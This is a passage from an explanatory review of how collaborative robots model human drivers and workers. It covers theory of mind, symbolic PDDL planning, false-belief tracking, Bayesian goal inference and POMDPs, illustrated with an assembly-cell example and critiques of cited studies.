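| Blindspot-Protective | Dislikes having another car in its blind spot |
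| Panicking | Has the reduced limits, and stops dead if a car is less than two lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay just in front of the robot's car instead of keeping clear |

Most of these have counterparts at a workbench. The person may not see an arm coming from behind, may think only about the next screw, or may snatch a part from the rack before the arm can reach it.

With the altered drivers, the theory-of-mind model did better at first, and the black box caught up in most cases once it had enough data. Surprisingly, the black box never overtook the theory-of-mind model, even though it could adapt its predictions to the altered driver while the theory-of-mind model kept making a false assumption. This was because the planner looked only a few steps ahead, and some wrong predictions happened to compensate for that.

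A wrong prediction can improve the result when the planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that merging in front of the aggressive driver loses the robot 3 points over those steps, because the driver is slow to give way, but gains it 10 points later on the open road. Waiting scores 0. With a correct prediction, the planner counts only the loss of 3, so the robot waits. The theory-of-mind model wrongly predicts that the driver will brake early, which makes merging look like a gain of 1. The robot therefore merges and finishes 7 points ahead of where waiting would have left it.

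So a better prediction doesn't always give a better plan, and the success of a plan is weak evidence that the model behind it was right. This is worrying for safety because Swamy and colleagues scored the robot by its total reward, which counts progress as well as avoiding collisions. The robot scored well by pushing in front of a driver who was more reluctant to slow down than it had predicted. An arm that made the same error in the assembly cell would move towards a person's hand because it had predicted that the person would pull the hand back.

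The researchers also tested models trained on the original driver with the altered drivers, a change similar to one a robot cell might face when a new worker arrives. The theory-of-mind model generally performed better. Several of the altered drivers were slower than the original, which made merging easier, and the theory-of-mind robot continued to merge. The black-box model had not been trained on drivers like these and predicted them badly. It performed well only when the new driver behaved much like the original.

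These results come from simulated people in one driving task, with one version of theory of mind, and the choice of task affected them. In an earlier version of the experiment, the robot came up behind a human driver and tried to get them to move out of its lane. Almost any prediction, even a random one, led to the right plan. Swamy and colleagues then designed the merging task so that modelling the robot's influence on the human would matter. A lot of bench work is more like the earlier task. If the person is absorbed in tightening a screw and the arm is delivering to an empty corner, a good model of their reactions will hardly change the plan.

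Swamy and colleagues expect that a black-box model would eventually outperform theory of mind in most settings, given enough data of the right kind. They suggest combining the two, so that the robot relies on assumptions about people while data is scarce and on learned patterns once it has plenty. In the assembly cell, ordinary deliveries would soon provide enough data. Trips and lunges for falling parts would stay rare for years, so the robot would still have to rely on its assumptions in those cases. But theory of mind is least likely to be right when someone trips, because that person is not pursuing any goal.

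## How does a symbolic model represent a shared task and keep the person and robot in agreement?

A symbolic model stores a robot's assumptions about people as named facts and rules. To keep the robot and person in agreement, the software must also record what the person believes, because a good plan can still go wrong if the person expects something else.

### A robot action with a safety rule

A predicate is a condition that is either true or false of particular objects, such as whether the arm is holding a certain tube. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot starts it, and effects, which describe what should be true afterwards. Roboticists commonly write these in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. In the assembly cell, carrying a tube along the short path might look like this:

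```
(:action carry-over-left-tray
  :parameters (?t - tube)
  :precondition (and (holding ?t)
                     (at arm rack)
                     (hand-clear left-tray))
  :effect (and (at arm bench)
               (not (at arm rack))))
```

The name `?t` is a placeholder that the planner fills with a particular tube. The precondition `(hand-clear left-tray)` is a safety rule that allows this path only when no hand is above the left tray. Another action, `carry-round-left-tray`, would have the same effects without the safety rule but would take one second longer.

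To predict the result of an action A in a state s, the planner deletes some facts and adds others:

Γ(s, A) = (s \ Del(A)) ∪ Add(A)

As Quartey explains, any fact that an action doesn't mention stays unchanged. Suppose the arm is at the rack with an empty gripper, no hand is above the left tray, and the goal is to have a short tube on the bench. The only useful first action is to pick up the tube, which adds `(holding short-tube)`. The arm can then carry the tube along either the short path or the detour and put it down. The planner chooses the short path because it is a second quicker. If `(hand-clear left-tray)` is missing from the state, only the detour is possible. This planner doesn't weigh delay against the chance of an injury, so it would take the detour even if that added an hour.

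PDDL describes actions separately from the current facts and the goal, so delivering a long tube next requires a new goal but no new actions. Designers can also add facts about the person. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes a PDDL planner that considers the person's physical and mental state.

Classical PDDL treats an action as instantaneous, so the planner checks the safety rule only for the moment when the arm sets off. A hand may arrive half a second later. Temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of states, can express a stronger requirement:

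(¬b) U (g ∧ ¬b)

Here b means the arm and a hand are both above the left tray, g means the tube is on the bench, and U means "until". The formula requires the robot to deliver the tube eventually and b to be false at every step up to and including the delivery.

A planner can prove that a plan satisfies this formula, but Quartey points out that such a plan is correct only relative to its specification, its action model, and the link between its symbols and real objects. Nothing in the action model above moves a hand, so a hand that is clear at the start stays clear in the model. The proof would therefore be easy, but it would give very little assurance that a real hand stays clear.

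### Scene graphs

The planner's facts can come from a scene graph, in which each node is an object, a place or a person, and each link is a relation such as "in" or "on". In the cell, links might join a connector to the left tray, the tray to the bench, and the person to their right hand. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, use a scene graph to represent a home robot's rooms, locations and objects, and a PDDL file to describe what actions do. One network detects new objects in the camera image, another outlines them, and depth readings place them in three dimensions.

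Nodes can also store measurements such as position and size, and software can use these to compute predicates. For example, `(hand-clear left-tray)` might mean that every detected hand is at least 20 centimetres from the tray. The planner receives only "true" or "false", so it treats a hand 21 centimetres away the same as one two metres away. At the standard reaching speed of 2.0 m/s, the nearer hand would reach the tray in about a tenth of a second.

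### Learning the symbols instead of writing them

The usual complaint about symbolic models is that people have to build them by hand. In *ExoPredicator*, Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had simulated robots learn most of the symbols themselves. The robot starts with built-in skills, such as picking and placing, and a few basic predicates, such as whether it is holding an object. A large language model then reads recordings of the robot's attempts and proposes new predicates. Each is a short Python function that queries a vision-language model about the camera image and returns true or false. The software adds the proposals one at a time and keeps those that make the recorded events more probable, while favoring fewer predicates.

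The robot also learns what Liang and colleagues call exogenous processes, changes that continue without further action from the robot, such as a jug filling under a running tap. Each process has conditions that must hold at the start, others that must hold throughout, an effect, and a probability distribution over the delay before the effect. A planner can use this model to decide whether to wait for the jug to fill or do something else in the meantime. A person's hand moving towards a tray would also be an exogenous process, so this kind of model could supply what the carrying action lacks.

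Liang and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tabletop worlds. In each, the robot trained on one or two tasks, with one demonstration per task, and practised for up to three rounds. It then attempted 50 new tasks with more objects and harder goals. It solved nearly all of them in three of the worlds, which involved pouring coffee, toppling dominoes and steering a ball with fans. It solved over 80 percent in the other two, which involved watering plants and boiling water. A reinforcement-learning method without an explicit model did not reach a high success rate even with about a thousand times as much practice.

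The learning process needed both the language model's suggestions and the statistical test. Without the suggestions, a single process sometimes had 2⁵⁰ possible conditions, far too many to score. The test meant the robot didn't have to rely on the language model's guesses about how an unfamiliar world worked. The results are impressive for so little data, but none of the five worlds contained a person, and people are much harder to predict than a jug under a tap.

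Xiao and colleagues address a different gap, where the robot's model lacks something the task requires. For example, a robot asked for a zero-sugar drink may have no drink in its scene graph. A language model generates hypotheses, such as that there is a drink in the fridge and that it contains no sugar. The software marks each hypothesis as true, false or unknown and creates an action for checking it. Each action has its own preconditions. To check what is in the fridge, the robot must be in front of it with the door open. The planner heavily penalizes using an unchecked hypothesis, so it usually schedules the check first.

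In one run, the robot found a drink in the fridge, picked it up, detected that it was the wrong kind and then found the right one on the kitchen island. A robot can also form hypotheses about the effects of its actions. A humanoid setting a microwave predicted that a button would add ten seconds, pressed it, detected that the display rose by five seconds and corrected its model.

The tests covered a simulated block world, eight household tasks in five simulated homes, and five tasks in a real home, where a wheeled robot called Fetch attempted each task three times with each planner. In simulation, planners restricted to the original model consistently failed. Planners that added hypotheses did much better, and those that treated the hypotheses as uncertain beat those that treated them as facts. The gains carried over to the real home, but 15 runs per planner is limited evidence. The team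 also retried failed movements until they worked and reset the scene by hand after drops, so the home trials tested the robot's planning but not its physical reliability.

A robot can harmlessly test a hypothesis by pressing a light switch, but it would be unacceptable to test a hypothesis such as "the person will move their hand when the arm approaches" by acting on it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their planner may be too optimistic when decisions involve risk. It plans as if each check will succeed and deals with failures afterwards, and it can't distinguish a hypothesis that is almost certainly true from one that has a 50% chance of being true.

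### Shared mental models

*Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes a mental model as a person's internal simulation of their surroundings, the task and the possible plans. In a team, the model also includes predictions of teammates' beliefs, abilities and roles. A team has a shared mental model to the extent that its members' models match. Common ground is the part of the shared model that each member can count on the others to know. If the person and the robot both know that the next tube is long, but the person isn't sure that the robot knows, the person may still stop to check.

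Studies of human teams support the idea, finding that teams whose members' models agree more closely tend to perform better. *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (Gervits, Thurston et al., 2020) tested whether robots benefit too. Each participant played an astronaut in virtual reality and mainly had to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover reported them. Meanwhile, some of the spacecraft's 72 fuel tubes became damaged, and the participant had to switch off a damaged tube before one of two robots could repair it. The robots looked for damage on their own but also took spoken commands.

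Gervits and colleagues analysed data from 26 people, 13 in each of two conditions. In one condition, both robots used a single store of facts about the tubes and about each other. In the other, each robot had its own store and learned what the other robot had done only if the participant told it.

| Average result | Separate stores | Shared store | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
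| Accuracy on the map | 63% | 81% | Yes |
| Duration of the task (longer is better) | 516 s | 689 s | Yes |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% | Yes |
| Time to repair a tube | 160 s | 138 s | No |
| Workload rating | 4.24 | 4.12 | No |
| Situational awareness rating | 5.73 | 5.59 | No |

Robots with separate stores often ended up in the same wing of the spacecraft, or went to a wing the other had just dealt with, and each move took about 30 seconds. Robots with a shared store needed less supervision, so the participant had more time for the map.

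The differences are large for such a small study, but the exclusions are a concern. The team recruited 36 people and dropped eight for finishing close to the minimum possible time or scoring zero on the map. The study compares these same outcomes, so the size of the gap could depend on which condition those eight were in.

The shared model also connected only the two robots. It contained no information about what the person knew, and participants were no better informed about the situation when the robots shared the model. The result is good evidence that robots coordinate better with common records, but it provides little evidence about agreement between a robot and a person, and none about injuries, because the robots were virtual.

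### Tracking what the person wrongly believes

Suppose the person in the assembly cell goes to get a coffee. While they are away, the robot moves the remaining connectors to the right tray and tightens a screw under the car's base. The person comes back with outdated beliefs about where the connectors are and whether the screw is tight.

*Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) gives a planner rules for predicting false beliefs before they arise. The planner stores the value of each fact separately for the robot and the person. It also labels each fact as observable, meaning that anyone in the same place can see it, or inferable, meaning that a person learns it only by performing the action that changes it or being there when it happens. When the person returns to the bench, the planner updates their belief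 about the position of the connectors, which is observable, but not about the tightness of the screw, which is inferable.

The planner then tests whether the remaining false belief matters by comparing what the person would probably do next given their own beliefs with what they would do if they knew the truth. If the possible actions or their results differ, the robot has to correct or prevent the false belief. Here, the person might tighten the screw again and strip the thread. The planner searches for the smallest set of facts the robot can share to remove the problem, and the robot says, for example, "I've tightened the screw." Or it can wait to tighten the screw until the person is back to see it, so that the false belief never arises. If the robot has only wiped the rack in the meantime, it says nothing.

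The team tested the planner on 1,536 computer-generated problems about cooking pasta, packing boxes and servicing a car. Their previous planner solved 18.7 percent of them, and only 7.1 percent of those in which the person started with a false belief. The new planner found a valid plan for every problem. More than 87.5 percent of the problems involved some false belief, but only 72.6 percent of the plans contained a message to the person, or 68.1 percent when the robot could also delay actions. The planner therefore leaves out messages that are unnecessary by its own definition of what matters.

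The work by Favier and colleagues involved no human participants. Its rules assume that anyone at the bench has noticed everything visible there, so the planner would predict that the person will reach for the right tray even if they hadn't looked at it. Kolb and colleagues use a stricter line-of-sight check. Favier and colleagues' model also has no fact to represent an object's absence. If someone wrongly believes that the pasta is in the kitchen, the model still attributes that belief to them while they stand in a kitchen without any pasta.

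The test of relevance may be too narrow for safety. Suppose the person believes that the arm has finished for the day. If the designers' model of the person contains only assembly steps, the model predicts that the person will reach for a connector next, whether this belief is true or false. The planner would therefore not correct the belief, even though it is the one most likely to get someone hurt.

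Judging when to step in is much harder when the robot has to work from what it sees. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated homes, where a robot watches continuously and should help only once a false belief or an unstated goal is blocking the person. The paper's system, which keeps a table that separates facts about the home from each person's beliefs, intervened correctly in only 36.63 percent of cases and got the task right in only 14.36 percent. Vision-language models queried directly at every step stayed below 12.05 and 3.80 percent. Keeping a record of beliefs may have helped, but the system also had learned rules for when to reason and when to act, so the improvement can't be attributed to the table alone.

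### Finding and explaining the difference

Model reconciliation is the process of finding where two models differ and explaining or removing the differences that matter. Many earlier methods required the robot to have a full model of the person's beliefs. Besch and colleagues avoid this by starting from the user's question, since someone who asks why the robot can't do something evidently believes that it can. Their wheelchair-mounted arm lets its user correct a mistaken entry about a microwave in its model.

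Their software looks for the reason in four steps. It checks whether the robot's model includes that type of object, whether the action is in fact available, and whether the robot has located such an object in the current scene. Finally, it searches the blocked actions for a missing precondition. The step where the search stops identifies the disagreement. In the assembly cell, the person might ask, "Why can't you bring the tube straight over?" The search would reach the last step and find that `(hand-clear left-tray)` was missing, and the robot could reply that it had no confirmation that the tray was clear.

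The team ran its 40 test episodes on a digital copy of the robot. Thirteen were about missing objects, 11 about unmet preconditions, and 16 about how to recover when the robot can't find an object. The recovery suggestions, such as moving the wheelchair for a better view, were right 78.1 percent of the time. One of the researchers graded the answers, and so did the language model that had produced them. Their grades agreed closely, but this is less reassuring because the model was grading its own answers.

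If the camera still can't find an object that the user insists is there, the software adds the object to the model on the user's word alone. This makes sense for a missing mug, but in the cell the person could say "My hand isn't there" and remove the fact that was stopping the arm. A sensible design would let the person's word make the robot more careful immediately, but would require confirmation from a sensor before making it less careful.

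Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, start from the assumption that neither side has the full picture. They look for explanations that minimise

d(π_H(R), π_R) + d(π_R(H), π_H)

Here π_R is what the robot will actually do, π_H(R) is what the person expects it to do, and d measures the difference between them. The second term makes the same comparison between what the person will do and what the robot expects. A conversation starts when the person interrupts or when the robot sees them do something unexpected. A language model then identifies which side lacks a fact, and the person repeats any new fact back to the robot. Keeping the person and robot in agreement is a good aim for safety because a person who correctly predicts the arm's movements can keep out of its way. Moorman and colleagues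 propose an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, but they report no results.

Researchers have paid little attention to whether people accept such corrections, according to *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots* (2025). In *Using Theory of Mind in Explanations for Fostering Transparency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), 143 participants rated a robot as more transparent when it explained its actions, but gave lower ratings when the explanations took account of what they already knew. This may be because tailored explanations leave out things that people want to hear to be sure the robot has them right.

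### Are readable models safer?

Because a symbolic model is readable, an engineer can inspect the rule about the left tray before the cell opens and, after a near miss, find out which fact was wrong. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, describe the case for symbols as a common language between people and AI. They also warn that symbolic systems are brittle when information is incomplete, and information about a moving person is nearly always incomplete.

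A planner can check a rule only against the facts it receives. Suppose a hand is above the left tray during 60 of the day's 300 deliveries, and the camera software wrongly reports the tray as clear in one of every thousand such cases. About once every 17 working days, the arm would start moving toward the tray while someone's hand was above it, even though the plan had passed the planner's safety check. Making the rule easier to read would not change this number. *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026) reports that most planning methods for collaborative assembly don't check whether the state the robot perceives satisfies the assembly's constraints. Such a check would catch at least some errors.

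The planner's record of what the robot's own actions achieved can also be wrong. After the gripper closes, the planner records that the arm is holding the tube, but the tube may have slipped. Quartey's PACTS method trains skills that predict, along with each movement, which predicates should become true, and it updates these predictions as new images arrive. This helps a planner detect failed steps. Quartey notes that the outputs are still predictions and do not independently measure whether the action succeeded.

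A readable model can also leave out a hazard. In the water-boiling world of *ExoPredicator*, water spills if the tap runs with no jug under it or with a full one. The robot learned the first condition but missed the second, which partly explains why it failed some tasks. A person reading the learned rule would have found it clear and correct, and would have noticed the gap only if they had already thought of full jugs.

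Hypotheses don't reliably fill such gaps. Xiao and colleagues assume that the instruction mentions any concept the model lacks. The robot can learn from "bring a zero-sugar drink" that it needs to find out about sugar, but "bring a tube" gives it no reason to find out about a colleague's long hair or a loose sleeve near the gripper.

Under the closed-world assumption, which treats missing facts as false, two rules that seem to mean the same thing can produce opposite behavior. A designer could write the safety precondition as `(not (hand-above left-tray))` instead of `(hand-clear left-tray)`. If the arm blocks the camera, perception adds no fact about the tray. With the first version, "hand above the tray" is missing and therefore false, so the precondition holds and the arm proceeds. With the second, "hand clear" is missing and therefore false, so the precondition fails and the arm takes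 the detour. A reviewer who didn't think about missing facts could easily approve the dangerous first version.

The second version is clearly better, but it works only if the perception system waits for a full, recent view of the tray before marking it clear, and removes that mark when the view is lost. With a third value for "unknown", or a probability attached to each fact, the planner could detect when the view is missing. Any of these precautions would slow the robot down, because the arm often blocks the camera, and the robot would then take the long way round an empty tray.

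## How does a robot infer what a person is trying to do?

A robot can measure where a person's hand is with a camera, but it has to infer the person's goal from the movement. The usual method assumes that people tend to move in ways that serve their goals.

### From a movement to a belief

Bayesian goal inference is the kind of update that raised the belief in "connectors" from 60 to 86 percent in the assembly cell. The belief in a goal g before the movement is called the prior, P(g), and the probability that someone with that goal would move in this way is called the likelihood:

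P(g | movement) ∝ P(movement | g) × P(g)

In that example, it was simply an assumption that the movement was four times as likely for one goal as for the other. A real robot needs a way to work out the likelihood, and nobody has counted how often people with each goal make each possible movement. Roboticists commonly use a formula instead:

P(movement | g) = exp(β × V_g) / Z_g

V_g is the value of the movement for goal g. Z_g is the sum of exp(β × V_g) over all the movements the person could have made, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter, β, controls how strongly the model favors the actions that best serve the person's goal. When β is zero, every movement is equally likely whatever the goal, so the robot learns nothing about the goal from watching the person. When β is very large, the model gives the best movement a probability close to one.

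In the assembly cell, let the value of a position be minus its distance from the tray in metres. The value of a movement is then the number of metres it brings the hand closer. Set β to 10, give the two trays equal priors and assume that Z is the same for both. If the hand moves 0.10 m closer to the left tray and 0.02 m further from the right one, the odds in favour of the left tray are

exp(10 × 0.10) / exp(10 × −0.02) = e^1.2 ≈ 3.3

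Odds of 3.3 to 1 equal a probability of 77 percent. This belief becomes the prior for the next step, so a second movement of the same kind multiplies the odds by 3.3 again, to about 11 to 1, or 92 percent.

The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Belief in the left tray after one movement | After two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 56% | 62% |
| 10 | 77% | 92% |
| 50 | 99.8% | over 99.999% |

Depending on β, the same 20 centimetres of movement would leave a robot almost undecided or practically certain about what a person is trying to do. A designer can fit β to recordings of people at work, and the robot can also lower it when a person becomes unpredictable.

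Assuming that Z is equal is reasonable while both trays are some way off and the hand can move freely in any direction, but not when the robot's arm is in the way. Someone who swings their hand to the right to get round the arm may look as if they want an axle when they are heading for the left tray. Measuring distance along a path that avoids the arm would help, but this requires knowing which path the person considers clear.

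### Does guessing the goal help?

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) tested this kind of inference on people who worked with virtual robots online. Each participant and a robot had to clear five or six circles from a screen as quickly as possible. Either could clear some circles alone, while others needed both at once. The participant clicked on a circle to send a cartoon figure on a scooter to it.

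Each participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot kept to its original plan unless the plan became impossible. The reactive robot replanned each time the participant reached a circle, and the predictive robot replanned while the participant was still moving toward one. For half the participants, the predictive robot inferred the goal from the figure's movement. For the other half, the software gave it the goal as soon as the participant clicked.

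The team recruited 234 people and analysed data from 196, after excluding 32 who failed attention checks and six because of an experimental error. Each person completed 45 trials.

| Comparison | Time saved per trial | Gain in ratings (7-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactive robot against fixed | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Predictive robot that inferred goals against reactive | 0.47 s | 0.91 |
| Predictive robot that received goals against reactive | 0.69 s | 1.44 |

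The robot that inferred goals was wrong 27 percent of the time on average, ranging from 15 to 41 percent depending on the layout. It still saved about two thirds as much time as a robot with perfect knowledge. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to constant replanning, which quickly corrected wrong guesses. Participants also preferred the predictive robots, and this preference grew with experience.

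The study measured speed and preference but not physical safety. Its nearest equivalent to a collision was both partners going for the same circle, which happened 14.6 percent of the time with the reactive robot, 8.6 percent with the one that inferred goals and 1.5 percent with the one that was told them. Fewer clashes are encouraging, but a clash in this study wasted only a little effort. A robot arm that is wrong about a person's goal 27 percent of the time could be moving towards their hand during some of those errors.

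Goals were also easier to infer in this task than in real work, because participants chose a destination but didn't control the path, so they couldn't hesitate or turn back. The team made the figure travel in a curve because a straight path would have revealed the goal almost immediately. It also picked layouts in which it expected the predictive and reactive robots to perform differently, so the average benefit in ordinary layouts could be smaller. In factories that schedule the work in advance, the robot may have little to infer. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that people in such settings prefer the robot to take the lead.

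### Waiting, asking or acting

At every step, that predictive robot acted on the single likeliest goal. It had no way to work out that waiting for more evidence would be better. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, provides one. It treats the person's goal as part of the hidden state, updates a belief about that state after each sensor reading, and assigns a reward to each action in each state. The value of taking action a when the belief is b is

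Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′)

R is the immediate reward the robot expects. The sum covers every reading o the robot might get next, and V(b′) is the value of the belief it would then hold. The discount factor γ is below one, so later rewards count for less. Because future beliefs have a value, an action can be worth taking for what the robot would learn from it.

Suppose the hand's first movement raised the robot's belief in "connector" to 77 percent, so the person probably needs a tube. Fetching the right part saves 10 seconds, fetching the wrong one wastes 20, asking a question distracts the person for 7, and waiting for another movement takes 1. We ignore discounting for simplicity.

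| Option | Expected saving |
| --- | --- |
| Fetch a tube now | 0.77 × 10 − 0.23 × 20 = 3.1 s |
| Ask which part the person needs | 10 − 7 = 3 s |
| Wait for one more movement | at least 0.64 × 7.5 − 1 = 3.8 s |

If the next movement is the same size as the first, it has a 64 percent chance of also pointing left. If it does, the belief rises to 92 percent, and fetching the tube is worth 7.5 seconds. If it points right, the belief falls back to 50 percent, and the robot can do nothing if no other action is better. Waiting is therefore the best option. If the question took only two seconds, asking would be worth 8 seconds and would clearly be the best option.

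*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) uses a POMDP for a repair task on a grid of twelve squares. Two of the corners contain broken devices. To repair one, the person must have picked up a component from a toolbox, and the person and the robot must both be at the device. The robot doesn't know which device the person wants to repair first. In the computed plan, the robot goes to the left device and waits. If the person approaches, it stays to help, and if they head for the other corner, it goes there instead.

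Planning this way requires a model of the person. The person's sensible choices depend on what the robot will do, but the planner hasn't decided that yet. The team therefore first calculated how the person would act if they also controlled the robot. It then allowed for the person's mistakes with a setting called temperature, which works like 1/β.

Ten people played the task as a computer game, with eight rounds for each of three robots. The robot that expected near-perfect choices succeeded in 16 percent of rounds, compared with 81 and 75 percent for the two that allowed for noisier behaviour. Players often forgot to pick up a component and had to go back for it. The first robot's plan didn't cover this, so it got stuck repeating itself, while the others usually recovered.

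Ten players is a small sample, but the gap is large and the explanation is convincing. Allowing for more mistakes also took far more computing because there were many more possible paths. Preparing the three plans took under two minutes, 38 minutes and 108 minutes. A real bench has many more possible states than twelve squares and three devices.

Some designers add even more hidden state. In *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026) include the person's motivation and aggression in a model they tested in simulation. Their robot chooses among three safety circles around the person. The smallest covers the normal working area, the next covers fully outstretched arms, and the largest covers a fall. They acknowledge that the smallest doesn't guarantee safety if the person stretches or falls unexpectedly. A better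 estimate of motivation or aggression wouldn't solve this, since a calm, motivated worker can still trip.

### When the person changes their mind

If the model assumes that the goal never changes, evidence for an old goal can keep the belief from changing long after the person has abandoned that goal. In the two-tray example, once the hand has made 0.60 m more progress toward the left tray than toward the right, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favor of the left. If the person then decides they want an axle, the hand has to undo all 0.60 m before the odds return to even.

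A simple remedy is to allow for a small chance of a switch at every step. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) assumes a 99 percent chance that the person keeps the same intention from one camera frame to the next. At 30 frames a second, that means an intention lasts about 3.3 seconds on average. The robot therefore never starts a frame more than 99 percent sure of any goal, and old evidence gradually counts for less.

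Fading can discard evidence that still matters. Someone who switches from a stew to a salad can still use the vegetables they have chopped. The software in *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) keeps several candidate sets of past actions that could all belong to the same recipe. If adding a new action leaves no set that fits a known recipe, the software infers that the goal has changed. It then searches past actions for sets that, with the latest action, fit a new recipe, dropping the most specialised actions first.

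The team tested this on 870 pairs of recipes with simulated cooks, who switched recipes at a random point and in one condition also made mistakes in 10 percent of their steps. Their method settled on the right recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps than an earlier Bayesian method that relied on a short history. When the cook never switched, the two methods settled at about the same time. In a single demonstration on a real robot, one of the researchers abandoned a berry smoothie for a fruit parfait. The new method detected the switch when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, while the older method did not reliably detect it until the final step.

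The software detects a change of goal only after the person takes an action that rules out the old one. This is early enough to stop a robot from fetching the wrong ingredients, but may be too late for an arm already passing over a tray. The planner also takes two to five seconds to choose each action, and the method assumes that the person and the robot take turns.

### Several intentions at once

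A person reaching towards a robot's arm may want the part beside it, or may want to take hold of the arm and guide it. The person's goal and the way they want to work with the robot are separate intentions, and the second can matter more for safety.

Huang and colleagues built a system that tracks a person's intent with a two-layer model. The person lines up pairs of electrical connectors at four places on a table, and a real robot arm pushes each pair together. The lower layer estimates which place the hand is heading for. The upper layer estimates whether the person is working independently or wants to guide the arm by hand to repair a failed push. The lower layer passes evidence from the hand's movement to the upper layer, whose estimate then refines the lower layer's.

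When the software infers that the person wants to guide the arm, the arm stops avoiding the hand and starts moving towards it. If the inference is wrong, the arm moves towards a hand it should be avoiding. To limit this risk, a verification layer keeps checking the hand's direction until the person touches the arm. If the hand is heading elsewhere, the arm goes back to avoiding it.

Ten people tried four versions of the robot, six times each. The team added random errors to the robot's pushes so that some would fail.

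| Version | Time | Person's energy | Failures per trial | Perceived safety (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot works independently | 103 s | – | 1.84 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Person guides every push | 64 s | 31.8 J | 0 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Intention tracking | 171 s | 13.4 J | 0 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Intention tracking with verification | 167 s | 8.9 J | 0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Intention tracking removed the failures with much less physical effort than constant hand guiding, but it was the slowest approach. Verification raised trust, but people still felt less safe than with either of the simpler robots. The difference from the robot that worked independently was not statistically significant. One participant felt unsafe because the arm was trying both to avoid collisions and to cooperate.

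That feeling seems reasonable, because in 33 of the 57 trials with verification, the arm began at least one approach that the software later judged to be a mistake. The check also needed more than a second of strong evidence before it called off an approach. Running the arm at 30 percent of its maximum speed reduced the danger, but a system that tests whether it should approach a person by starting to approach them is a poor basis for a safety function.

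### Goals that are not on the list

All these methods choose from goals that a designer has listed. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to propose the goals. For example, if a person says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water, the model suggests dishes that fit both, scores them, and revises the list after each step. A planner then searches a few steps ahead for actions that would help with the most likely dishes.

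The robot can also ask a question when its uncertainty outweighs the cost of interrupting. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), which is zero when one goal is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n goals are equally likely. The robot asks if

H > C(t) × log n

C(t) is the penalty for interrupting at time t. It is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot doesn't pester the person. In the two-tray example, the belief of 77 percent after the first movement has 78 percent of the maximum entropy, and the belief of 92 percent after the second has 41 percent. If C were 0.5, the robot would ask after the first movement but not the second. When the robot asks, it picks the question whose possible answers would reduce the entropy most on average.

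The evaluation covered 967 simulated cooking sessions, with recipes averaging about 23 steps. Without asking questions, the method made 4.9 mistakes per session, compared with 11.4 to 13.4 for alternatives that used only language or only actions. But its top guess about the dish was right only 57.5 percent of the time, barely better than the best alternative at 56.7 percent. It apparently avoided mistakes largely by choosing actions that suited several likely dishes. When it asked about two questions per session, its top guess was right 75 percent of the time and mistakes fell to 4.1. With a larger language model, it was right 79 percent of the time and made 3.1 mistakes.

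A couple of well-chosen questions did more to identify the goal than the more sophisticated inference did. However, the simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and real people may give vague answers. Only three trials used a real robot, and each step in them took 12 to 14 seconds to compute. That delay might be acceptable for deciding which ingredient to fetch, but a person can finish reaching for a connector in a fraction of that time.

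### Robots that make people reveal their goals

A robot can also arrange the work so that the person's next action reveals their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* uses the term "critical decision point" for a situation in which people with different goals would take different next actions. The planner measures how much the expected actions differ for each pair of goals, adds up these differences, and searches for robot actions that lead to situations where the total is high.

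In the paper's cooking task, the robot takes on steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon, and leaves the person the steps that only a few recipes need. In the assembly cell, the arm could fetch a screwdriver that both jobs require, so the person would have to reach next for either a connector or an axle.

In simulation, recipes took 18.7 steps on average, and the robot's mistakes added only 0.70 steps with this method, compared with 7.02 to 11.0 with three others. In two demonstrations on a real robot, with a researcher as the cook, the method added one and three steps, while the others added seven to ten. The planner assumes that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout, so a person who picks up the wrong part at a critical decision point would mislead it badly.

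The same paper also uses the idea against an opponent, in a game of hide-and-seek. The robot lets the hider see it, which makes the hider flee towards a critical decision point. It then moves out of sight and watches where the hider goes next. On real robots, this strategy caught the hider in 27 steps on average, while two simpler strategies took 24 and 39 more steps. A worker might object to a robot arm that moved in order to provoke a reaction, even if the tactic is acceptable in a game.

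A robot inevitably has some influence on how people behave around it. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) points out that people may learn to drive aggressively around a car that always yields. Workers could similarly learn to reach in front of a robot arm that always gives way, and a model fitted to their earlier behaviour would become outdated.

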